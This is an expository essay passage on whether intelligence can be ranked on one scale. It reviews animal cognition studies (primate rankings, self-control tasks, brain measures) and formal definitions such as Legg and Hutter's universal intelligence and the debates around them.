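Macphail's null hypothesis has an unfair advantage, because it stands whenever the evidence is inconclusive, and its defenders can always think of another contextual variable. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, agree with Macphail that there are no differences in kind but think that species differ in degree. They suggest that the main difference is how far an experimenter has to allow for contextual variables. This seems sensible, because an ability is less useful if an animal can use it only when conditions suit it. But experimenters may find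 it easier to invent tasks that suit apes, who are fellow primates, than tasks that suit fish. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, go further, arguing from research on birds that intelligence varies between species and that some of what birds do goes beyond learning by association, which Macphail thought might explain most animal intelligence.

### Two rankings of primates

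The most direct answer to Macphail is to compare animals with similar bodies on many different tasks. A badly designed apparatus might explain why apes beat monkeys at one task, but it is unlikely to explain the same result in nine. Deaner, van Schaik and Johnson (2006), in *Do some taxa have better domain-general cognition than others?*, chose primates because most of them rely on sight and are good with their hands. They collected published experiments on 24 genera (groups of closely related species), covering nine kinds of task and 30 procedures. In one task, the animal had to work food off a bent wire, which sometimes meant pushing the food away first. In another, it had to see which of several crossing strings led to food. Other tasks tested memory for hidden food, sorting objects and picking the odd one out.

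Their statistical model describes the performance of genus *i* in procedure *j* as

*Z*ᵢⱼ = *θ*ᵢ + *η*ᵢ,g(ⱼ) + *ε*ᵢⱼ.

Here *θ* is the general ability of the genus, *η* is any special strength or weakness it has at that kind of task, and *ε* is random error. No value of *η* was significantly different from zero, though *η* would account for most of the differences in performance between genera if primate minds were mainly collections of special abilities. Without *η*, the model correctly identified the better genus in 194 of 229 pairwise comparisons, or 85 per cent, and including *η* gave the same total. Great apes did significantly better than every other group.

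This is good evidence that some primates are better than others at a wide range of tasks, but the 85 per cent figure slightly overstates how well the ranking predicts performance. Deaner and colleagues fitted *θ* to the same comparisons that it then "predicted", and even with random results, the best-fitting order would get more than half of them right. Several genera took part in only one procedure, and the orangutans' first place in a test of memory over delays of up to three minutes was based on a single orangutan. The method also imposed some of the order, because if genus A clearly beat genus C, and B lay between them without differing significantly from either, the researchers usually ranked them A, B, C. There were also real exceptions to the ranking, such as a learning test in which macaques did better than chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans. Deaner and colleagues themselves call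 the notion of ranking animals on a one-dimensional scale of intelligence "flawed". They claim only that some primates have one or more abilities that help in many situations.

The second ranking is based on published reports of primate behaviour instead of laboratory tests. Reader, Hager and Laland (2011), in *The evolution of primate general and cultural intelligence*, searched more than 4,000 articles from 75 years of primate research. They counted reports of new solutions to problems, learning from others, tool use and the extraction of hidden food, and added published figures on deception. Scientists watch chimpanzees far more than lorises, so the researchers corrected for the number of articles on each species. Across 62 species, the five measures had an average correlation of about 0.6, and one component accounted for 65 per cent of the variance. The result held when they left out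 the great apes. The component's share of the variance fell to 53 per cent when they allowed for similarities between related species.

The scores they derived from this component don't form the traditional ladder of lemurs, monkeys and apes. Apes averaged 1.55 on a scale where the average species scores 0. Old World monkeys averaged −0.02, New World monkeys −0.26 and prosimians (lemurs and their relatives) −0.48, but these three groups did not differ significantly. High scores appeared on four separate branches (capuchins, baboons, macaques and apes), which suggests that high general intelligence evolved at least four times. So Hodos and Campbell's tree is compatible with giving each species a score.

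Reader and colleagues found that their scores accounted for 36 per cent of the variance in the laboratory measure that Deaner's team had compiled. That correlation of 0.6 is far higher than Macphail's hypothesis can easily explain, but low enough that two primates could easily rank in opposite orders on the two measures. *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* (2013) reports that chimpanzees and bonobos, orangutans and capuchins account for 96 per cent of recorded cases of tool use by primates. But counting reports may underestimate species that can use tools and don't need to. Rooks, for example, use tools in captivity but apparently not in the wild.

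Even the gap in intelligence between apes and monkeys is uncertain. Amici and colleagues (2010) tested four great ape species and three monkey species on three tasks. They found no clear division between the two groups because the ranking of the species changed from task to task.

### Self-control in 36 species

In a study published in 2014, Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species, including primates, elephants, birds and rodents, on two tasks that require an animal to resist an obvious but wrong move. *The comparative science of “self-control”* (2015) describes both tasks. In the cylinder task, an animal learns to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in at the end. The experimenter then replaces the tube with a transparent one, and the animal fails if it bumps into the side while reaching straight for the food. In the "A-not-B" task, an animal repeatedly finds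 food in one place, then watches the experimenter move it to another, and fails if it searches in the old place. Absolute brain volume was the best predictor of success. Social group size, which many biologists had expected to matter, was a poor predictor.

Studies of birds soon complicated this result. Kabadayi, Taylor and colleagues found that three members of the crow family did about as well as great apes on the cylinder task (*Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation*, 2016). Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin then tested great tits, whose brains have 0.1 per cent of the volume of a chimpanzee's. The tits passed 80 per cent of the time, nearly matching crows and apes (*High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*, 2018).

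Birds do much worse on the A-not-B task. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalyses MacLean's data and reports that monkeys and apes were the only group to beat chance, and that scores are linked to brain size only among them. It concludes that this form of self-control is unique to monkeys and apes. Three bird species and one rodent are weak evidence for such a broad conclusion, and the birds may have failed for another reason. In *Does absolute brain size really predict self-control?* (2016), Jelbert, Taylor and Gray trained some New Caledonian crows to follow food as a human hand moved it. Those crows were then more likely to pass the A-not-B task than crows with other training. Part of the difficulty had been following hands, the sort of contextual variable that Macphail warned about.

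Great tits therefore score close to chimpanzees on the cylinder task, but birds as a group score far below monkeys on the A-not-B task without extra training, even though both tasks were supposed to measure the same ability. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues (2018) found no clear pattern in whether individual animals that do well on one test of self-control do well on others. It may be a mistake to speak of a species' level of self-control, let alone to treat it as a sign of general intelligence.

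### Specialists

An animal's outstanding skill at one task may reveal little about the rest of its mind. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and finds its stores by memory months later. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) explains that when a species faces the same problem for many generations, natural selection can produce a dedicated solution that is fast and reliable but typically useless for anything else. The paper gives the example of a digging wasp, which measures a hole before putting a larva and its prey inside. The sequence looks like careful planning, but an interrupted wasp has to start again from the beginning.

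Defenders of a ranking can therefore say that these feats don't count as intelligence. Macphail takes this view of birdsong. If a songbird and another bird did equally well on every laboratory problem, he would call them equally intelligent, even though only the songbird can learn songs. This use of the word is reasonable, but it amounts to giving song learning and seed memory a weight of zero. Wechsler's test counts memory as part of human intelligence, so someone could just as reasonably give the nutcracker's seed memory some weight.

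The most famous challenge to human superiority also concerns memory. Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), described a young chimpanzee, Ayumu, who had learned the order of the numerals 1 to 9. Five numerals appeared at random places on a touchscreen, then turned into white squares, and Ayumu had to touch the squares in the order of the numerals they had replaced. When the numerals were visible for only 210 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move around the screen, he was right about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 40 per cent for university students.

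But Ayumu had practised far more than the students. Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported in 2009 that two people who practised the task became as accurate as he was. The contextual variable this time was practice, and it had made humans look worse than they are. The result is still weak evidence against Yudkowsky's diagram, because a chimpanzee that can equal trained humans at even one demanding memory task is not below the village idiot in everything.

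Pigeons have a more durable advantage in recognising rotated shapes, a skill that IQ tests also measure. People take longer to recognise a shape the further it has been turned. Pigeons respond about equally fast at every angle, perhaps because a bird looking down at the ground has no fixed idea of which way is up. Humans therefore do not outperform pigeons on every task. But only a ranking that gave rotated shapes an absurd weight would put pigeons above humans, so this exception does little to undermine a single scale. Exceptions matter more when two species are otherwise close. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) compares ravens with chimpanzees and orangutans on a broad set of tasks first designed for apes and children. It reports similar skills, so whether ravens or apes rank higher depends on the choice of tasks and weights.

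### General intelligence within a species

People often confuse two claims about animals. One is that some species do better than others at many tasks. The other is that, within a species, individuals that do well at one task tend to do well at others, the pattern that *g* summarises in humans.

Neither claim implies the other. Suppose that average scores in a maze and on a puzzle box are both 20 for mice, 50 for monkeys and 80 for apes. Both tests rank the species in the same order, even if the mice that do best in the maze do no better than other mice on the box. Now suppose that ravens average 80 on the box and 20 in the maze, while rats average 20 on the box and 80 in the maze. Each species may have a strong *g*, with the same individuals tending to do best on both tests, but we still can't say whether ravens or rats are more intelligent.

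Reader and colleagues make the same distinction and warn that their component describes differences across species, so it may not be the same as human *g*. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (2021) adds that standard estimates of ability are relative to the population tested, so they can't properly be compared between two populations, even if both took the same tests.

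Evidence for *g* within species is growing but mixed. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) tested cotton-top tamarins, a small South American monkey, on 11 tasks and found a general factor that accounted for a small but significant share of the variance. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) report a general structure in pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*. Burkart and colleagues conclude that the studies up to 2017 were consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but caution that a statistical factor is not yet evidence of reasoning or flexible behaviour. Researchers had increasingly checked whether the factor was linked to these abilities in rodents, but hardly at all in primates or birds.

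They also explain why animals might have general intelligence at all, given that abilities specialised for particular tasks require fewer resources. Unpredictable surroundings favour animals that can learn, and young animals can find out what is worth learning by copying experienced adults. A skill acquired by slow general learning can later become automatic, so that it looks like an inborn specialisation. For example, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a potential tool, while genetically indistinguishable chimpanzees from other communities do not. A fast, effortless skill is therefore weak evidence that an animal has only special-purpose abilities.

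Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, tried to measure how strongly animals' scores on different cognitive tests correlate. They doubted the usual method of extracting a main component, which can give spurious results, so they collected 555 of these correlations instead. The average was 0.185, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. They regard this as relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals. The correlations were significantly positive in all four mammal species they could check and in five of seven bird species.

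A short calculation shows why their method matters. If every pair of *n* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, the main component accounts for a share

(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

of the variance. Four tests with a correlation of 0.185 give 0.39, or 39 per cent. That sounds just like humans, in whom Burkart and colleagues say that *g* typically explains around 40 per cent. But four completely unrelated tests would give 25 per cent, and ten tests with a correlation of 0.185 would give only 27. The share depends heavily on the number of tests, while the average correlation does not.

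The true correlation in animals may be higher than 0.185, because a distracted or frightened animal gives an unreliable score and unreliable scores weaken correlations. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of the variance in scores was noise, a true correlation of 0.37 would appear as 0.185. Even 0.37 is well below the average correlation of about 0.6 across species in Reader and colleagues' data. Primate species differ from each other in a more general way than individual animals of one species do. This supports a ranking of primates more than it supports the idea that human *g* is one instance of a factor found throughout the animal kingdom.

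### Brain size, encephalization and neurons

Measuring brains would avoid the problems of testing, provided that we knew which measurement to use. The encephalization quotient (EQ) divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for a mammal of its size. In the classic version, both masses are in grams and

expected brain mass = 0.12 × (body mass)^(2/3).

A 50-kilogram chimpanzee has an expected brain mass of 163 grams. Its actual brain weighs about 400 grams, so its encephalization quotient (EQ) is about 2.5. If the chimpanzee weighed 70 kilograms and had the same brain, its EQ would be 2.0, although it might be just as clever.

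The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her colleagues have promoted a different measure: the number of neurons, especially in the cerebral cortex. The table compares the measures. The neuron counts are from her group, and the EQ values are mainly from Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke's 2005 review *Evolution of the brain and intelligence*. All figures are approximate.

| Animal | Brain mass | EQ | Neurons in the cortex |
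|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.5 kg | 7.5 | 16 billion |
| Chimpanzee | 0.4 kg | 2.5 | 6–7 billion |
| African elephant | 4.6 kg | 1.3 | 5.6 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 0.05 kg | 4.8 | 1.1 billion |

The elephant ranks first by brain mass and the capuchin last. By encephalization quotient (EQ), the capuchin ranks second, well ahead of the chimpanzee, and the elephant ranks last. By number of cortical neurons, the order is human, chimpanzee, elephant, capuchin. Humans rank above chimpanzees and capuchins on all three measures, but the order of every other pair changes at least once.

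Neuron counts give the most familiar ranking here, and they help explain the intelligence of crows. In *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016), Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted about 1.2 billion neurons in a raven's pallium, the part of a bird's brain that corresponds to the cortex. That is about as many as a capuchin has in its cortex, although the raven's whole brain weighs only 14 grams. But in 2014 Heidi Mortensen and colleagues estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than twice the human number. Ranking humans first therefore requires another factor, such as how the neurons connect or how fast signals travel between them.

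Within a group of related animals, some brain measures predict cognitive performance. In Reader and colleagues' data, the volume of the neocortex (on a logarithmic scale) shared 55 per cent of its variance with their score for general intelligence. The ratio of the neocortex to the rest of the brain shared 35 per cent, but the amount by which the neocortex exceeded the size predicted from the rest of the brain shared only 1 per cent. Chappell (2016), in *Bird brains*, notes that absolute brain size predicted which birds did best on the motor self-control task, though birds equalled primates with much larger brains. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025) cites a comparison of 39 carnivore species in which relative brain size predicted success at solving a problem, but describes the hypothesis that brain size predicts cognitive ability as highly controversial.

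So no single brain measure works for every species, and choosing between them is circular because we test them against rankings based on behaviour. We prefer cortical neuron counts to brain mass because elephants seem less intelligent than people, and we distrust EQ because capuchins seem less intelligent than chimpanzees. A brain measure can extend a behavioural ranking to a related species that nobody has tested, but it can't settle a disagreement between behavioural rankings.

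### Animals, children and AI on the same tests

Comparative psychologists have spent a century devising tests that need no language, which makes these tests attractive for evaluating AI. In 2019, researchers in London and Cambridge held a competition using the Animal-AI Environment, a simulated arena with food, walls, ramps and transparent barriers. An AI controls a simple body that has to reach the food. Many tasks, such as going round an obstacle or remembering that food still exists after it rolls out of sight, copy animal experiments.

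In *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (2022), Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues compared 52 children aged six to ten with 30 AIs on the tasks. The two groups did about equally well at basic navigation, but the children were much better at making detours, working out where hidden food must be and keeping track of objects out of sight. Both groups did badly when they had to use tools. In *A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (2024), another team tested language models in the same arena. The models could complete some of the tasks without any special training, but children still outperformed them.

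AI companies have since replaced all of these systems with far more capable ones, so the results don't show how today's AI compares with a child. They also include no live animals, and a crow that goes round a real barrier takes a different test from a program that steers round a simulated one. The results do provide a check on Bostrom's timeline, whose first stage was an AI that could get through a cluttered environment as well as a mouse. AI had gone far beyond every animal in language before it had mastered tasks that psychologists designed for animals. The language models of 2024 could already write essays and pass professional examinations, but they were worse than six- to ten-year-olds at getting to food in a simple arena.

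## Can one number be defined for every possible mind?

Every ranking of animals depends on which tasks the researchers chose. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) proposes a formula that includes every possible task, which might avoid this problem. The formula gives a single number to any agent, from a fly to a supercomputer. Legg and Hutter meant it to be an absolute measure, unlike IQ. It ranks all minds on one scale, but their order depends on how much weight each task gets.

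### The universal intelligence measure

Legg and Hutter condensed many experts' definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. In their mathematical version, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of their examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads, earning a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent eventually notices and changes its guess.

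The agent needs no instructions, because the rewards guide it. It can be anything that takes in information and acts, including a person pressing keys. Its universal intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E.

The terms have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks each action, given everything that has happened so far.
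- μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it.
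- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's score.

K, known as Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Patterns make that program shorter. A short program can print a trillion zeros, but a typical random string of the same length has no pattern to exploit, so its shortest program is about as long as the string itself.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that IQ tests already rely on this principle. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, but the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers for *k* = 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. An agent that expects simple patterns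 does well if simple environments have the most weight.

The formula ranks very simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores lower than one that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded, and that agent scores lower than one whose table also takes account of its previous moves. Planning ahead also raises an agent's score. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down and collects about sixteen times as much. An agent that considers only the next reward will nearly always rest. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter devised and no computer could run, is at the top of the scale. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen, gives simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

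Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov, ranks below the agent with the simple table because chess is only one environment and it is useless in others. If the shortest program for chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect play adds at most 2^(−1000) to the score, which has 301 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

Legg and Hutter do not know how humans would score on their formula. They suggest that people might not score very high compared with some machine learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing information from the senses. The formula gives little weight to tasks that take a long program to describe. Tasks in physics and law presumably do, so being good at either would add little to a person's score. The formula might place a mouse and Einstein close together, but nobody has calculated a score for either.

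Nobody could calculate such a number exactly, because no program can find K for every environment. Legg and Hutter compare this to randomness, which mathematicians can define well even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. A practical test could try an agent in a large sample of environments and weight the results. Legg and Veness took up this problem in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). The comparison with randomness is, I think, a fair defence, because a quantity can be well defined even if we can only estimate it, but the weights are a more serious problem.

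### How the weights decide the ranking

Suppose there are only two environments, and agents A, B and C earn these rewards in them:

| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.8 |

Let *w* be the weight of environment 1, so that environment 2 has a weight of 1 − *w*. The scores are then

A: 0.9*w* + 0.2(1 − *w*) = 0.2 + 0.7*w*

B: 0.5*w* + 0.7(1 − *w*) = 0.7 − 0.2*w*.

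A scores higher than B when 0.9*w* is greater than 0.5, which means *w* is greater than 5/9. B scores higher when *w* is less than 5/9. The rewards alone do not show which is more intelligent.

C scores 0.8 + 0.15*w*, which is higher than the scores of A and B for every weight from 0 to 1. Because C dominates A and B, it comes first under any rule that rewards better performance, including rules that don't use weighted averages. If an agent's score were its worst result, for example, C would get 0.8, B 0.5 and A 0.2.

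In Legg and Hutter's formula, the weight of each environment depends on the length of the shortest program for it. If that program has 3 bits for environment 1 and 4 bits for environment 2, the weights are 1/8 and 1/16. Environment 1 then has two thirds of the total weight, and A scores higher than B. If each length changes by one bit, to 4 and 3, environment 1 has only one third of the total weight, and B scores higher than A.

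Oldenburg and colleagues regard such weights as a sign of realism about intelligence, because adding up rewards from different environments assumes that the rewards are comparable. Some researchers who like the general approach still reject the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The razor is a rule about what to believe when the evidence leaves several possibilities open. Someone could accept it and still think that success in a complicated hospital should count for more than success in a simple coin game.

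### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program also depends on the language it is written in. The formula uses the language of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. If one machine can imitate another using a translating program of *c* bits, switching to it adds at most *c* bits to any K. Ten extra bits hardly matter for a string whose shortest program has a billion bits. But each bit can halve or double a weight, so a 10-bit translator can change a weight by a factor of 1,024.

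Legg and Hutter admitted that a different reference machine could change the order of agents. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple, and they found that natural choices of machine did not much change the order of their simple agents. Leike and Hutter later showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) how large the effect can be when the machine need not be simple.

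Their proofs use environments that are like heaven or hell. In one such environment, the right first action might earn the agent the maximum reward forever, while any other first action earns nothing forever. If this environment gets 99.9 per cent of the weight and all the others share the remaining 0.1 per cent, the weighting is still valid because every environment counts for something. An agent that makes the right first choice then scores more than 0.999, and one that does not scores less than 0.001, whatever else it can do.

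Anyone can choose the environment so that AIXI's first action leads to a state with no further reward, which gives the supposedly perfect agent a score near the bottom of the scale. A similar construction takes any computable agent and punishes every departure from what that agent would do. For every computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is therefore a reference machine on which it gets almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective".

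A learning agent may never recover from bad initial assumptions. If it wrongly expects an action to lead to disaster, it never tries the action and so never discovers the mistake. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that prediction doesn't have this problem, because changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors. A forecaster who wrongly expects rain will still see the sun come out and can correct the assumption.

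Leike and Hutter agree that these reference machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to identify natural machines by how easily they could simulate each other, but the calculation had no stable answer. Another idea is to allow only machines with a short translator to and from some standard machine, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

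Υ is a family of scales, one for each reference machine. If two agents perform very differently in simple environments, all the ordinary scales may rank them in the same order. A consistent ranking is much less assured for a physicist and a language model, whose strengths lie in complicated environments, where the choice of machine could matter a great deal.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

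Some critics say that the no-free-lunch theorems prove universal intelligence impossible. These theorems, best known from a 1997 paper by David Wolpert and William Macready, show that all algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems when every problem is given equal weight.

Suppose, for example, that an agent sees three binary digits and has to guess the fourth. There are 16 possible four-digit sequences. Each three-digit opening, such as 010, begins two of them, one ending in 0 and one ending in 1. Every rule for guessing is therefore right in exactly 8 of the 16 cases, whether it continues the pattern or breaks it.

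Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not give all environments equal weight. They are right, since "continue the pattern" is the better rule if sequences with a simple pattern count for more. But the theorems do show that no learning method is better than the others without some assumption about which problems matter or are likely to occur.

Goldfeder, Wyder, the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and colleagues go further in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), calling Legg and Hutter's definition "not feasible". They argue that if an AI divides a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each task approaches zero, so an AI that concentrates on a few tasks will beat it. But Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a score, including weak ones, and doesn't require anyone to build an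 agent that excels in every environment.

The energy argument also assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others, but learning to read helps with both law and medicine. Even where specialists do win, the comparison is with a generalist that has the same resources. A machine with far more resources than a person could beat the person at every task, even if it lost to the best specialised machine at each one.

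The theorems therefore do not rule out agent C. If all possible problems are weighted equally and C does better than A in the environments on our list, C must do worse than A on some other problems. But those may all be patternless sequences that nobody needs to predict.

### Measuring learning and difficulty

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than how many it has. His definition, as quoted by Goldfeder and colleagues, is "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of the system's built-in knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and end up playing chess equally well, but one learned from a thousand games and the other from ten million. By Chollet's definition, the first is more intelligent. A calculator is excellent at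 arithmetic but has no intelligence by this definition, because it acquires no new skills.

This answers the worry that a machine might do well on a test only because programmers prepared it for that test. Chollet built a set of visual puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), designed to require little prior knowledge. But his definition still refers to a range of tasks, and one agent may learn languages quickly and mechanics slowly while another does the reverse, so the problem of A and B returns. Efficiency also differs from power, because a slow learner that has practised for the equivalent of ten thousand years may be able to do far more than a quick learner on its first day.

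Legg and Hutter take a middle position. Their measure gives higher scores to agents that learn from little data, because an agent that takes too long to learn misses out on rewards. It gives no extra credit for using less computing power. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller.

The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo has worked since the 1990s on tests that could apply to any kind of agent. His C-Test, which Legg and Hutter describe, resembles the series questions in an IQ test, but a formula gives the complexity of each question. Continuing a, d, g, j (the answer is m) has a complexity of 9, and continuing a, a, z, c, y, e, x (the answer is g) has a complexity of 12. The formula includes a program's running time as well as its length, which makes the complexity possible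 to compute. Each question also has one explanation much simpler than the alternatives, so the choice of reference machine matters less.

When people took the C-Test, the results looked reasonable. Legg and Hutter objected that the test measures only passive prediction, while success in the world also requires action.

A later paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric*, replaces the single number with two. Capability measures how much an agent can do, and generality measures how consistently it succeeds at tasks up to some level of difficulty. For example, if there are four levels with equally many tasks, one agent might solve every task at the two lowest levels and none above them, while another solves half the tasks at every level. Both solve half of all the tasks, so their capability is equal, but the first agent is more general.

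Using two numbers keeps information that an average would lose. But it requires a scale of difficulty that makes sense for every agent, even though some tasks, such as reversing a long string of digits, are hard for people and trivial for a computer. Legg and Hutter suggest calling a problem difficult if even its simplest good solution is complex. That definition does not depend on human abilities, but measuring complexity again requires a reference machine.

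### Is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any choice of weights for combining cognitive tasks into one intelligence score would be arbitrary. They imagine researchers who list all types of cognitive task, give each a weight, test a system on them and combine the results, perhaps with a formula under which failure at one important task lowers the whole score. If this "Model X" gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, there will always be an equally plausible "Model Y" that gives a very different result.

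They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. They draw the opposite conclusion because they see no correct way to list or weight the goals and environments. People do well in very few of the possible environments, and almost all our plans would fail in the deep sea or inside a star. They argue that it is anthropocentric to treat the tasks humans happen to favour as the standard of general intelligence.

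Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about A and B. A hospital could rank the two agents because it knows how much it needs each task done, but that ranking would measure usefulness to the hospital, and a shipping company might reasonably rank them the other way. But Model X and Model Y must rank C the same way, provided that they use the same list of tasks and give higher scores for better performance. Bostrom's superintelligence resembles C because it leads in "virtually all domains of interest", so it can be ranked without a score of 3.56 or any other number.

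Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, went further in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017). He argued that intelligence has many dimensions and that "smarter than humans" is therefore a meaningless concept. His examples include squirrels, which can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and calculators, which far outperform people at arithmetic. Kelly compares minds to symphonies, which differ in pitch, melody and tempo as well as in loudness, and he expects AI to produce many kinds of alien thinking.

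Kelly's examples show that humans do not dominate squirrels or calculators, but they leave open whether something could dominate humans. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". That prediction is meaningful because it could turn out to be true or false, and an entity that proved it false would be smarter than humans in a clear sense.

Kelly bases this prediction on an engineering rule that nobody can optimise everything at once, and on the history of machines. After 200 years of industry, machines as a class can beat people at running, lifting and cutting, but no single machine beats an average person at every physical activity. This is good evidence that having machines that succeed in each domain does not automatically produce one that succeeds in all of them.

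Software may be easier to combine. Suppose a program recognises which environment it is in and runs A in environment 1 and B in environment 2. It earns 0.9 and 0.7, so it dominates both A and B. In a physical machine with both a crane and a racing engine, the crane's weight would slow the machine down, whereas a program that is not running mostly takes up storage. Combining programs is still hard if a task needs several abilities at once, or if the system cannot tell which kind of problem it faces. These difficulties are practical, and the number of dimensions of intelligence does not make them insoluble.

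### What "virtually all domains" hides

Dominance doesn't require weights, but it still depends on the list of domains. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent dominates any other if the list includes every computable environment. For any agent, there is an environment that rewards the action it takes at some point and punishes every other action. For example, an agent that walks into walls does best in an environment that rewards walking into walls.

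For this reason, Bostrom's words "of interest" matter as much as "virtually all". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives the example of a car driven by AIXI. The car would be unsafe to ride in because AIXI would start with no knowledge of roads, although it would do better than Google's driving system in environments unrelated to driving. An agent with far less universal intelligence might well outperform AIXI in the domains that matter on Earth.

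Goldfeder and colleagues distinguish four possible lists of tasks: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, and anything important that humans can do. A machine could outperform humans on the last list while people remained better at activities that the list's makers thought unimportant. For example, software engineers might leave comforting a child off their list.

Whether one agent dominates another also depends on how finely we divide the domains. Agent C's 0.8 in environment 2 might be an average of 1.0 on written problems and 0.6 on practical ones, while B scores 0.7 on both. C dominates B if the two kinds of problem count as one domain, but not if they count separately. The more finely we divide human work, the more likely some person is to do some part of it better than any machine.

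Such exceptions need not matter much. Suppose a machine beats humans by 0.2 in 99 domains and trails them by 0.6 in one. Humans then have the higher weighted average only if that one domain carries more than a quarter of the total weight, since 0.6 × ¼ = 0.2 × ¾. Applying "virtually all" therefore requires some judgement about weights, but a very rough one may be enough.

An average across domains can mislead when a weakness in one of them, such as learning from experience, affects performance in many of the others. A machine that knew all of medicine but could not learn from its mistakes might fail in a hospital within a week. Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that AI still lacked this ability, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*.

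Bostrom's definition also leaves open which humans the machine has to beat. Beating an average adult in every domain is much easier than beating the best chess player at chess and the best physicist at physics. Beating all of humanity working together is harder still, and Bostrom calls a machine that does so by a wide margin a "strong superintelligence".

A superintelligence must "greatly" exceed human performance, so we need to measure how far one performance exceeds another within each domain, though not across domains. In some domains no intellect can greatly exceed us. For example, a careful person already plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

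### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

In December 2025, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether general intelligence exists. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence" and that people only seem general to themselves. He gave the example of chess, which he said humans "suck" at because they cannot search through enough possible moves or hold them in memory. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

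Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he argued that the brain is approximately a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and so could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He also found it remarkable that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone build a 747.

In their 2026 paper, LeCun and his co-authors deny confusing the two ideas. They say that humans have neither kind of intelligence, because with limited time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Even the world's best chess player, Magnus Carlsen, is good only by human standards, since writing a program that beats him is no longer particularly hard.

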